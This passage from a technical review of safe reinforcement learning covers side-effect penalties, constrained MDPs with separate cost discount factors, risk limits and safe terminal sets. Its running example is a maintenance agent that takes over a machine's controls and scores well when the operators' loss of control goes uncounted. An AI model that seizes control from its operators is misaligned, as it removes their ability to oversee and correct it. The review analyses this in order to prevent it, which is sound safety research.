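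### Whose abilities count

In all these versions, the reachable goals are those the agent itself could reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both the future-task reward and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. A maintenance agent that takes over the controls can still complete every future task, so it keeps the full 8.1 units of future-task reward, even though the operators may no longer be able to do anything. If the takeover earned 9 units during the visit, the agent's total would be 17.1, which is more than it would get for careful work.

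Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead score the end state by its value to whoever acts next. They assume a set of possible value functions for those others, with a probability P(V) for each, and pay the agent when it reaches an end state s′:

$$r(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal} \\ \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal} \end{cases}$$

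Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, and the "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weigh it against the others' welfare. A more cautious version replaces the average with the lowest value among those the possible value functions give. Another uses min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward by making others worse off but gains none by making them better off.

The version that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) published a year later compares this reward with one modelled on Krakovna and colleagues' method, but without its baseline policy. The agent prepares food in a shared kitchen, and someone else cooks afterwards. In one task, an agent with no extra reward leaves the fridge open and ruins the remaining ingredients. Both extra rewards prevent this, because the two cooks have the same abilities. When the next cook's abilities differ from the agent's,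 the considerate agent sometimes avoids harm that the other method doesn't prevent. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) mentions students with severe allergies. Traces of an allergen on a work surface don't limit what a robot can cook, so a score based on the robot's own abilities would not fall.

Giving a small weight to another agent's reward can be enough to change what an agent leaves behind. In a grid world called Craft-World, two agents working at the same time each needed the same key to finish a job. The first agent also received the second's reward, weighted by α₂. With α₂ below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key and the second failed, with rewards of −24 for the first and −123 for the second. With any larger weight up to 1, the first agent spent one extra step returning the key, and the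 rewards became −25 and −33. Above 1, it let the second agent finish first, which roughly swapped their rewards and left the total unchanged at −58.

An agent that cares a lot about others can end up interfering with them. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 units whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the learning agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 units to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. The fence prevents a harm that someone else would have caused, and a baseline policy would have removed the reason to build it. The version with min(V(s′), V(s₀)) doesn't solve this in a changing environment. Its reference point is the starting state, so an agent would still gain by preventing losses that were going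 to happen anyway.

The reward can also discourage an agent from finishing. If the others' future value is negative, as it is when they receive a negative reward at every step, the agent can avoid the penalty by never reaching an end state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if there is no discounting, its own reward is negative at every step, and finishing is possible. A fixed time limit also prevents the delay, provided the designer scores the state at the cut-off.

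The greatest difficulty is finding the value functions. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest learning them by watching people, running simulations or asking a crowd, but they did not try any of these. In most of their experiments, they gave the agent the correct value functions. They also acknowledge that there is no agreed way to put different people's gains and losses on one scale.

A less demanding version needs only a list of things other people might want to do and the states from which they can start each one. The agent earns more when people can still start more of them from the end state. Suppose the list for the machine has ten entries, including changing its settings and switching it off. Careful work preserves all ten, the shortcut four and the takeover five. If each preserved entry is worth 1 unit, careful work totals 18 and the shortcut 14. The takeover also totals 14, even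 when it earns 9 units during the visit. If the list covers only the goods the machine can produce, the takeover preserves every entry and scores highest, with 19. So the designer has to recognize control of the machine as something the operators use and include it in the list.

People also need to know how to use what the agent leaves behind. If an agent changes a machine's password and tells nobody, the machine still works but nobody else can use it. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, study side effects like this one, which change what others know or believe. They extended an existing method to avoid some of these side effects in certain cases, but consider the general problem unsolved.

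### Preferences in the starting state

If nobody can supply the others' values, the agent may be able to infer them from how they have kept the environment. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually been acting in an environment long before an agent arrives. If a room full of people's belongings contains an unbroken vase that would be easy to knock over, those people have probably been taking care not to break it.

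Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps before the agent starts in state s₀. It looks for the reward weights θ under which the observed state is most likely:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \ln \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past ending in } s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have led to s₀. The algorithm models Alice as someone who usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward for its assigned task. Because the inferred reward depends only on the state, it can also score an end state.

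Shah and colleagues compared the method with relative reachability in several grid worlds. Agents using either method avoided breaking a vase and stepping on a toy train. In another world, the train needed a battery to keep running, and the assigned reward did not depend on the train. Relative reachability counted using up the battery as damage, so its agent let the train stop. The inference method treated the missing battery and the running train as evidence that Alice wanted the train to run, so its agent replaced the battery. The inference method can distinguish wanted irreversible changes from unwanted ones, which a measure of reachability alone cannot do.

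The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because her behaviour then gave no evidence about it. The agent walked through the vase, while relative reachability protected it. The method worked again when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting position from the algorithm, because some possible starting points would have led her past the vase. This weakness could matter a great deal for an agent with abilities that people lack. For example, if operators could never overwrite a machine's control software, finding it intact doesn't show that they care about it.

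The method also needs to know how the environment works, which features might matter, and roughly how long people have been acting there. The agent learns little if the assumed time is too short, and if it is too long, the agent still tends to learn what to avoid but gets worse at working out what Alice wanted done. Some preferences leave no such trace. For example, Shah and colleagues note that people want oxygen in the air but did not put it there.

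### Larger environments

No one appears to have tested the future-task reward itself in a much larger environment, even since 2025. The nearest recent work uses different measures or solves a different problem. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen parts of an environment and defines side effects as the number of other variables that differ between the first state and the last. This count is much easier to compute than reachability, but it treats a moved cup and a smashed one the same if each changes one variable.

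Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended inference from the starting state in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*. They replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. In simulated robot environments, their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled from an expert's behaviour. This shows that the inference can work without a complete list of possible pasts, but reproducing a skill is a different task from leaving things undamaged while doing another job.

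Household robots use similar evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot decides where to put new objects by looking at how someone has already arranged part of a home. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) adds help from a language model and warns that methods relying on context alone may struggle in rooms with few objects. It also reports improvements over earlier language-model methods on PARSEC, a standard test of object placement. These robots are assigned to tidy, so the results don't show whether the same evidence would restrain a robot with a different task.

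Other researchers try to preserve people's choices without inferring what they want. They build on empowerment, a measure of how much an actor's choices affect what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues had rejected the agent's own empowerment as a score because maximising it would encourage interference. They also noted that an agent could swap one option for another without changing the total, for example by breaking a vase while saving a dish of sushi.

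Recent papers measure the human's empowerment instead. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the person has a real decision to make. The training needs only records of human work, not a statement of the person's goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) covers many possible goals at once, but it assumes the AI has a model of how people would behave given each goal and of how the environment responds.

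## What does a longer horizon for safety costs change?

Because a score for the end state is part of the agent's reward, a large enough task reward can outweigh it. A designer can instead total harm separately, over a longer horizon than reward, and require it to stay under a limit. The agent then gains nothing from reward after the episode, but later damage still counts toward the limit.

### A budget for harm

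The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the formal name for an environment with states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost function, which assigns a number c to the harm done at each step, and a budget d for the total. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give reward and cost a discount factor each. With γ_r for reward and γ_c for cost, the agent's problem is

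$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\right] \le d$$

In the maintenance example, with harm again measured as lost output, the shortcut has a safety cost of 10 units at γ_c = 0.9. A budget of 1 rules it out no matter how much reward it earns during the visit, whereas a penalty of 10 would not stop the agent from taking a shortcut that earned 20. Like the penalty, the budget rules out the takeover only if the designer counts the operators' loss of control as a cost. Costs can also give the agent a reason to seek control, if control helps it prevent losses.

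Learning algorithms often enforce the budget by putting a price on cost. The price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, turns the problem into

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

Training improves the policy under the current penalty weight, then raises the weight if the policy's safety cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. Sun, Kim and How (2020) point out in *FISAR* that these adjustments often overshoot and oscillate, so a policy can break the limit repeatedly during training.

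With equal discount factors, the algorithm can simply subtract λc from the reward at every step and train on the difference, as in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018). With different factors, the same objective becomes

$$J_r - \lambda J_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_r^t \left( r_t - \lambda \left(\frac{\gamma_c}{\gamma_r}\right)^{t} c_t \right)\right]$$

If γ_c is larger than γ_r, the weight of cost relative to reward grows at every step, and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward can't reproduce that growth. An algorithm with a longer horizon for costs therefore usually needs a second critic to estimate future cost, as the ordinary critic estimates future reward.

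### Damage that arrives fifty steps later

Suppose the budget is 1 and an action causes damage 50 steps later, with a cost of 10. The cost discount factor determines whether the agent may take the action.

| Cost discount factor | Cost counted over all later steps | Cost counted up to step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05, within budget | 0 |
| 0.99 | 6.05, over budget | 0 |

The threshold is a discount factor of about 0.955 for safety costs, at which the discounted damage equals 1. The reward's discount factor can stay at 0.9 or lower.

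This comparison keeps the budget fixed while the horizon grows, which also makes the limit stricter on recurring harm. A budget of 1 allows a steady cost of 0.1 per step at γ_c = 0.9, but only 0.01 at γ_c = 0.99. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) multiplies discounted costs by one minus the discount factor to give a kind of average per step. If a designer fixes the budget for this average at 0.1, the allowed total rises to 10 at γ_c = 0.99, and the limit again permits the delayed damage. A designer who lengthens the cost horizon therefore has to decide whether to limit the total or the average per step.

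If the algorithm adds up costs only until an episode ends at step 10, the damage counts as zero at either discount factor, as the right-hand column shows. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a sum of this kind, with a cost of 1 for breaking a safety rule and 0 otherwise. It assumes that nothing after the end of the episode can change whether the agent met its requirements. That assumption suits the paper's example, in which a cart has to balance a pole and get past an obstacle, but it would not suit a machine that keeps running.

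Raising γ_c therefore has no effect on delayed damage unless the algorithm also has information about later steps. The designer can keep the environment running for at least another 40 steps, or the algorithm can bootstrap the cost. *MESA* (2021) describes a critic for the risk of failure with its own discount factor, γ_risk. Its learning target is

$$y = c + \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,(1 - c)\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s', a')$$

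where c is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 if it hasn't, and Q_risk is the critic's estimate for the next state and action. After a failure the target is just 1. Otherwise it is the discounted risk that remains, and an algorithm should keep this second term when a time limit stops the episode.

Like the reward critic in the bearing example, the cost critic can't learn about failures that never occur in its data, but it can be trained on different data. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) first train a safety critic in a practice environment where failures do no harm, then use it to restrict an agent learning a harder task. Long practice runs could in principle teach such a critic about slow damage while the task's episodes stay short. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. The failures they studied, such as a robot falling over or a hand dropping a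 cube, all happened within an episode.

### Two factors on paper, one in the code

Most work on constrained problems does not choose a separate horizon for costs, although it could. Sun and colleagues say that the discount factor for costs can differ from the one for rewards, but they use the same one "for notational simplicity". Berducci and Grosu define the problem with a single discount factor, as do *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026). *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a separate safety critic but sets the discount factor to 0.99, which it describes as the usual default.

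The clearest exception is the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, which gives the safety critic its own discount factor, γ_safe, and tunes it for each task during practice. They used discounting to keep the algorithm from attributing a failure to actions taken long before it, not to make the agent look further ahead. *Recovery RL* (2020) also trains its risk critic separately from the task policy, on experience labelled with costs instead of rewards, which makes a separate discount factor easy to add.

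Srinivasan and colleagues' method forbids an action if the critic's estimate of the discounted probability of failure exceeds a threshold ε. A failure that is certain to occur n steps ahead has a discounted probability of γ_safe raised to the power n. With ε = 0.05, the rule therefore blocks an action that leads to certain failure if the failure is at most 28 steps away at γ_safe = 0.9, or at most 298 steps away at 0.99. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the rule keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε, assuming that the critic is exact, its practice data cover what the agent later meets, a safe action always exists, and no action has a tiny but non-zero chance of causing a failure. Because the probability is discounted, the guarantee gives little protection against a failure well beyond the critic's horizon, even if that failure is certain.

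### Why the best policy changes with time

In the survey chapter *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz explain how problems with several discount factors arise. A manufacturer's production costs may fall over time as its workers gain experience, while its future income is discounted at the interest rate, and the two rates need not match. Different discount factors can also represent short-term and long-term goals, with the long-term factor close to 1.

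When γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, the weight of cost relative to reward grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 at each step. If a unit of cost and a unit of reward matter equally at step 0, then, as seen from step 0, a unit of cost at step 50 matters as much as about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) units of reward at the same step.

A longer horizon for safety costs changes the best policy even when all damage is immediate. Suppose an agent does a small job at every step, either quickly, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1, or carefully, for no reward and no cost. Its expected total cost must not exceed 1. A quick job at step t adds 0.9ᵗ to the total reward and 0.1 × 0.99ᵗ to the total cost. Each unit of cost therefore yields 10 units of reward at the start and less at every later step, so the agent should do its quick jobs as early as possible. The first ten bring the total cost to about 0.956. An eleventh would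 exceed the limit, so the best policy does that job quickly with a probability of about 48 per cent, which brings the expected total cost to 1. It does every later job carefully.

The agent with the small jobs has one constraint and tosses one weighted coin, which fits a general result that Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*. If some policy can meet the constraints, there is a best policy that eventually becomes stationary, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Before that point its choices may also depend on the time and on chance, but the number of extra actions it needs for randomising is at most the number of constraints.

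*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, with a single discount factor, a stationary policy (one that doesn't depend on the time) with some randomisation is optimal. If both factors were 0.99, for instance, the agent could do each job quickly with a probability of one in ten, for ever.

Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, show why the criterion with the largest discount factor takes over in the end. They consider a sum of several discounted criteria, such as reward minus priced cost. For two factors with γ_c the larger, the step from which cost alone decides is at most

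$$N = \min\left\{ n \ge 0 : \varepsilon_c > \left(\frac{\gamma_r}{\gamma_c}\right)^{n} \Delta_r \right\}$$

Here ε_c is the smallest loss, in priced cost, from a single wrong choice, and Δ_r is the largest difference that behaviour can make to total reward. However large Δ_r is, the ratio shrinks until its product with Δ_r is smaller than ε_c. If several actions are equally good for cost, the agent chooses among them by reward. In the example, a price of about 3.86 makes the agent indifferent at the eleventh job, so ε_c is about 0.39, while Δ_r is 10. The formula gives N = 35, which is a cautious bound because the agent stops doing quick jobs after the eleventh.

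In *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz show that sometimes no stationary policy (one that ignores the time) comes close to the best policy. An agent without a clock faces the same choice at every job, so it can meet the budget only by working quickly one time in ten. Its discounted reward is then 1.0, against about 6.7 for the policy that changes with time. Adding the step number to the state fixes this by turning the problem with several discount factors into an ordinary one. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for minimising one discounted cost while keeping another, with a different discount factor, under a limit.

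The designer may not want a policy that is careless early and careful later, and short episodes make this problem worse. If each visit lasts ten steps and starts with a fresh budget of 1, the agent can do all ten jobs quickly on every visit, with a safety cost of 0.956 each time. It never reaches the careful phase, and after a hundred visits it has caused almost 96 units of harm without exceeding its budget on any visit.

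A budget that applies only from the start can also allow very late damage. At γ_c = 0.99, damage of 10 that arrives after 300 steps counts as 0.49 at the start, which is within the budget. After 250 steps, the same damage is 50 steps away and counts as 6.05. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead limits the discounted cost still to come after every history the agent could reach. An agent under that constraint is not allowed to start a process that leads to the damage, because doing so would put it over the limit later. The constraint uses the same discount factor for reward and cost, and like any other constraint, it needs cost estimates that extend beyond the end of the episode.

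### Experiments on the cost horizon

Few published experiments vary the discount factor for safety, and those that do have found little effect. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter that changes an agent's unsafe actions. The paper had used a discount factor of 0.99 without tuning it, so it compared 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 (effective horizons of 50, 100 and 200 steps) on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with 10 training runs for each. Neither the final reward nor the number of safety violations changed significantly. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the cost horizon, because the paper does not show that the reward's discount factor stayed the same.

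*TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes a monitor that judges whether a robot trained by imitation is heading for failure. On a candy-picking task, raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 changed the monitor's AUROC by less than one point. AUROC is a standard measure of how well scores separate two classes, in this case safe and unsafe. The researchers chose 0.99 because its effective horizon of about 100 steps matched the robot tasks, which lasted 80 to 120 steps.

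Neither result is much evidence about damage that comes long after the act that caused it. Both were side checks on a default setting. In CartPole, a badly balanced pole also falls soon after the mistake, so even the shortest of the three horizons probably covered the failures that mattered. A direct test would fix the reward's discount factor, delay the damage by a known number of steps, and vary γ_c above and below the value at which the damage exceeds the budget.

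The strictness of the limit has clearer effects. Srinivasan and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal beyond two pits of lava, with random noise in its movements. The agent took a long way round the pits with a failure threshold of 0.05 and went straight between them with a threshold of 0.2. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* reports that stricter thresholds reduced the average number of failures but made the agent learn its task more slowly.

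### Errors and over-caution at long range

A longer horizon makes the cost critic harder to train. If its learning targets are too low by 0.01 at every step, it underestimates the total cost by 0.01/(1 − γ_c). That is 0.1 at γ_c = 0.9 and 1 at γ_c = 0.99, which is as large as the whole budget in the examples. Underestimates are particularly dangerous because training favours policies with higher reward whose estimated cost is within budget, and so favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

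The mathematical guarantees weaken too. Tangri and Calliess bound how far a policy can exceed its budget after one training update. If δ limits the size of the update and α measures how much the change of policy can affect expected cost from any one state, the bound is

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma_c}{(1-\gamma_c)^2}\,\alpha$$

Raising γ_c from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the permitted excess 110 times as large if δ and α stay the same. Restoring the old bound would require making δ about 12,000 times smaller, which would make training much slower. The bound also does not account for errors in estimating the costs.

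Removing the discount altogether causes other problems. For *TAIL-Safe*, a discount factor of 1 made every state's score equal to the worst moment on the path ahead, so the monitor could no longer distinguish states near the danger boundary from clearly safe ones. A designer can instead limit the long-run average cost per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) argues that discounted estimates are a poor guide when the real limit is undiscounted, and derives a bound on violations for average costs. An average suits a machine that leaks a little at every step, but it misses one-time losses, since a single loss of 10 averages to zero over an endless future. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* also shows that a weighted sum of a long-run average and a discounted reward may have no optimal policy.

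Errors in the other direction make an agent too cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a safety critic trained on all past experience can be too pessimistic, because the data include reckless behaviour from early in training. A sensible action then looks dangerous if a reckless one followed it. A longer horizon probably makes this worse, since the critic judges each action by more of what came later. To counter this pessimism, they train the critic on recent behaviour that the critic itself has already restricted.

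The remedy worked well in some tasks. A four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5 per cent of the time, while one without the safety critic fell about three times as often. When a robot hand had to rotate a cube, the restricted agent dropped it less often than any other agent tested, but an unrestricted agent did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the restricted agent's weaker performance to excessive caution. When no action meets the critic's safety limit, the agent takes the least risky one it can find, which typically steadies the robot but limits the reward it can earn for the rest of the episode.

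Raising the weight on safety costs to make up for a short horizon makes the agent overcautious in a different way. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* guides the policy with a discounted penalty but adjusts the penalty's weight according to the original constraint. Suppose that constraint covers enough later steps to include the full damage of 10 in the delayed-damage example, and that the harmful action earns 2 units more reward than the careful one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts the damage as only 0.05, so the weight has to rise to about 39 before the agent stops choosing the harmful action. The same weight applies to immediate harm, so the agent will give up about 39 units of reward to avoid one unit of immediate cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, a weight of about 0.33 is enough.

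### An average budget can permit a disaster

The budget in a constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost, an average over everything that might happen. Suppose a repair has one chance in a thousand of starting a fire that costs 900 units, and no other cost. Its expected cost is 0.9, which is within a budget of 1. A repair that always causes minor wear costing 1.1 units is over budget. A longer horizon would make the agent count a fire that breaks out later, but the budget would still limit only the average cost.

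Tangri and Calliess instead limit how often the total cost may exceed a level ℓ:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t > \ell\right) \le \varepsilon$$

This is a limit on value at risk, a measure from finance. With ℓ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it still permits the cheap repair, because the chance of a fire is below 1 per cent and the formula doesn't account for how bad the fire would be. Conditional value at risk is a stricter measure that averages the cost over the worst 1 per cent of cases. For the cheap repair that average is 90 units, which is above ℓ, so the same limit would rule it out.

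Both limits are hard to learn when ε is small, because only a few bad episodes carry any information. Tangri and Calliess replace them with a condition on the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, guarantees the limit whenever μ is below ℓ and

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \le \varepsilon$$

For the cheap repair, the variance is about 809 and the left-hand side is almost 1, so it fails the condition. The condition also rules out some policies that are safe enough, because it has to allow for every distribution with the same mean and variance. The method, Canary, uses the whole batch of episodes instead of only the worst ones. It adds the cost so far and the current value of γ_cᵗ, which works as a clock, to the state description. On three test environments, Canary was the only method in the comparison that reliably met the value-at-risk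 limit during training.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) also adds the cost so far to the state. It penalises individual violations rather than expected cost, and argues that a penalty on expected cost can't identify which actions led to a violation because it averages over all the runs. Its algorithms did better than leading methods based on expected cost, and about as well as a leading method based on conditional value at risk. The penalty may need retuning for each environment.

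None of these methods can respond to a disaster that is missing from the data. If a fire has one chance in a thousand of happening in each episode, about 90 per cent of 100-episode batches contain no fire. In those batches, the measured mean, variance and worst case are all zero, so the cheap repair passes every test.

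## Can an agent be required to finish where recovery is still possible?

A designer can forbid any plan that ends where recovery is no longer possible, however much reward it would earn, instead of limiting average harm. Engineers do this in model predictive control, a standard method for controlling systems such as cars and chemical plants. The controller uses a model of the system to plan a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new state. Although each plan is short, a condition on its last state can keep the system safe indefinitely.

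### Short plans with a safe ending

Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. The designer also chooses a smaller set B inside S, the terminal set, and a backup controller that can keep the machine in B forever once it is there. At each step the planner solves

$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r(x_k,u_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_k \in S \text{ for all } k, \quad x_N \in B$$

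where x_k is the state and u_k the action at step k of the plan.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. A planner that looks two seconds ahead and forbids only collisions would let the car keep its speed, because after two seconds it would still be 10 metres from the wall. By then it could no longer stop in time. Now suppose that every plan must end with the car's braking distance, v²/10 at speed v, no greater than its distance from the wall. Braking maintains this condition until the car stops, so braking can be the backup controller. A two-second plan can now hold the car's speed for at most half a second before braking.

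The controller always has at least one safe plan because it can reuse most of the previous one. After carrying out the first step, it can keep the remaining steps and add one step of the backup controller at the end. This new plan has the usual length and also ends in B. The controller may also find another plan with more reward.

The argument assumes that a safe plan exists at the start and that the model is right. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second every second, a car that starts braking 40 metres from the wall hits it at about 9 metres per second. The terminal set also has to be large enough to be useful. If it contained only states where the car is stationary, a two-second planner could never drive faster than 10 metres per second, because every plan would have to stop the car within those two seconds.

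The planner doesn't have to value anything that happens after its last step, so the method suits an agent with a short horizon for reward. But something has to run the backup controller afterwards. Unlike the car's controller, which keeps running, the maintenance agent leaves at the end of its visit, so its terminal set should contain only states that the operators or the machine's own shutdown routine can handle without it.

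### Learning a larger safe set

A formula describes the terminal set for a car and a wall, but finding a large set for a machine with many moving parts is much harder. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) starts with a small set B around a steady state, where a simple controller provably works. It then trains a backup policy to reach B from as far away as possible. The policy's reward is βᴺ, with β between 0 and 1, if it arrives safely in N steps and zero if it fails, so it learns to return quickly.

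The enlarged safe set contains every state from which the backup policy succeeds within a time T:

$$\mathcal{C}_T = \{\, x : \Phi(x,t) \in S \text{ for all } t \le T, \text{ and } \Phi(x,T) \in B \,\}$$

Here Φ(x,t) is the state the machine reaches after following the backup policy from x for time t. The system simulates the learned backup policy from the current state at every step, so nobody has to prove that it works from every state. A final layer in the task policy then replaces any action that would prevent a return to B with the nearest action that still allows one.

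Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles whose target paths were designed to leave the safe set. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, had to fly a loop that peaked at 3.5 metres while staying under a ceiling of 3 metres. They trained each method 10 times and ran 1,000 test episodes for each training run.

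| Method | Wheeled vehicle: safe episodes | Sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Learned price on violations | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Safety layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Safety layer, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

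The learned backup let the vehicles follow their paths much more closely because it could recover from more states. Near the quadrotor's ceiling, it could recover from 69 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 36 per cent for the hand-designed backup. In a separate test that gave the wheeled vehicle more time to recover, the learned safe set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible safe set within the slice of states that the researchers examined.

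When Yun and colleagues removed the safety layer from the trained quadrotor, none of its episodes were safe. The task policy had learned to perform well with the layer correcting it, but not to avoid the ceiling by itself. Adding the layer only after training also kept every episode safe, but made tracking 41 to 45 per cent worse. In both cases the safety came from the layer, so a designer can't remove it and expect the agent to stay safe.

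The guarantee requires a known model without chance events, or a simulator that lets the algorithm calculate the effect of small changes in action. Yun and colleagues did not test the method on real hardware.

### A value for the worst moment ahead

The exact method for finding the largest safe set is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works out from which states a machine can avoid failure whatever happens. Its computing cost rises so steeply with the number of variables that it is impractical for most large problems. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it so that a learning algorithm could approximate the answer. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

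$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(s),\; \max_a V(s') \,\right\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. The function l(s) is the margin of safety, which is positive in a safe state and negative in a failed one. For a robot among obstacles, it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A reward critic estimates the total reward along a path, whereas this value tracks the worst margin. Without discounting, the equation would be V(s) = min{l(s), max V(s′)}, and V(s) would be the worst margin on the best available path. A collision anywhere on that path would make V(s) negative, however safe the rest was.

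The undiscounted equation is difficult to learn from because it can have many solutions. If a parked robot stays where it is with a margin of 5, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which every number up to 5 satisfies. An algorithm that started with an estimate of −3 would never correct it. With any γ below 1, the only solution is 5. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a fixed policy. Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting an error to a hundredth could take 44 updates at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

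Discounting has a price, because it gives extra weight to the present margin. Suppose the margin is 1 at every step until an unavoidable failure n steps away, where it is −1. Working backwards from the failure gives

$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$$

The value is negative only while γⁿ is greater than one half. At γ = 0.9, it is negative for failures up to 6 steps away, and at γ = 0.99, up to 68. A doomed state farther from failure than that is classified as safe. As γ approaches 1, the set of states with V ≥ 0 approaches the true safe set.

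The warning's reach also depends on how the designer scales the margin. If a failure on the same machine scores −9 instead of −1, the warning reaches 21 steps at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99.

As with a cost budget, averaging over chance events can hide a rare disaster. A repair with a usual margin of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire at −900 has an average value of about 0.1, so it counts as safe. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by training against an opponent that picks the worst disturbance at each step. The repair's value is then strongly negative if starting the fire is one of the opponent's options, but if the designer leaves that option out, the repair still counts as safe.

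The method also uses the safety value to cap the value of future reward. Near danger, where the cap is low, the agent gains more from moving to safety than from continuing with its task. In 11 simulated robot tasks in which an opponent disturbed the robot, the average safety cost in testing was at most 0.03 per episode. On the hopping robot, the method earned a reward of about 3,270, compared with 1,170 for a separate filter that intervened only at the edge of the safe set. The filter had no violations in that task, so the method improved performance there, not safety.

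The theory guarantees safety at all times only when the values are exact and the problem has a finite number of states, so the guarantee doesn't cover the neural networks in these experiments. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a related learning rule converges to the solution of a discounted reachability equation as its time steps shrink, but a trained network's errors still have to be measured case by case.

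### An agent that must be able to return

It is simpler to define recovery as returning to the start, because this needs no separate list of dangerous states. In *Leave no Trace*, a second policy, called the reset policy, returns the agent to the start between attempts. It earns a high reward for reaching states like those in which episodes begin.

The reset policy also restricts what the agent may do during the task. Before an action is carried out, its critic estimates Q_reset(s, a), the reset reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The algorithm permits the action only if

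$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

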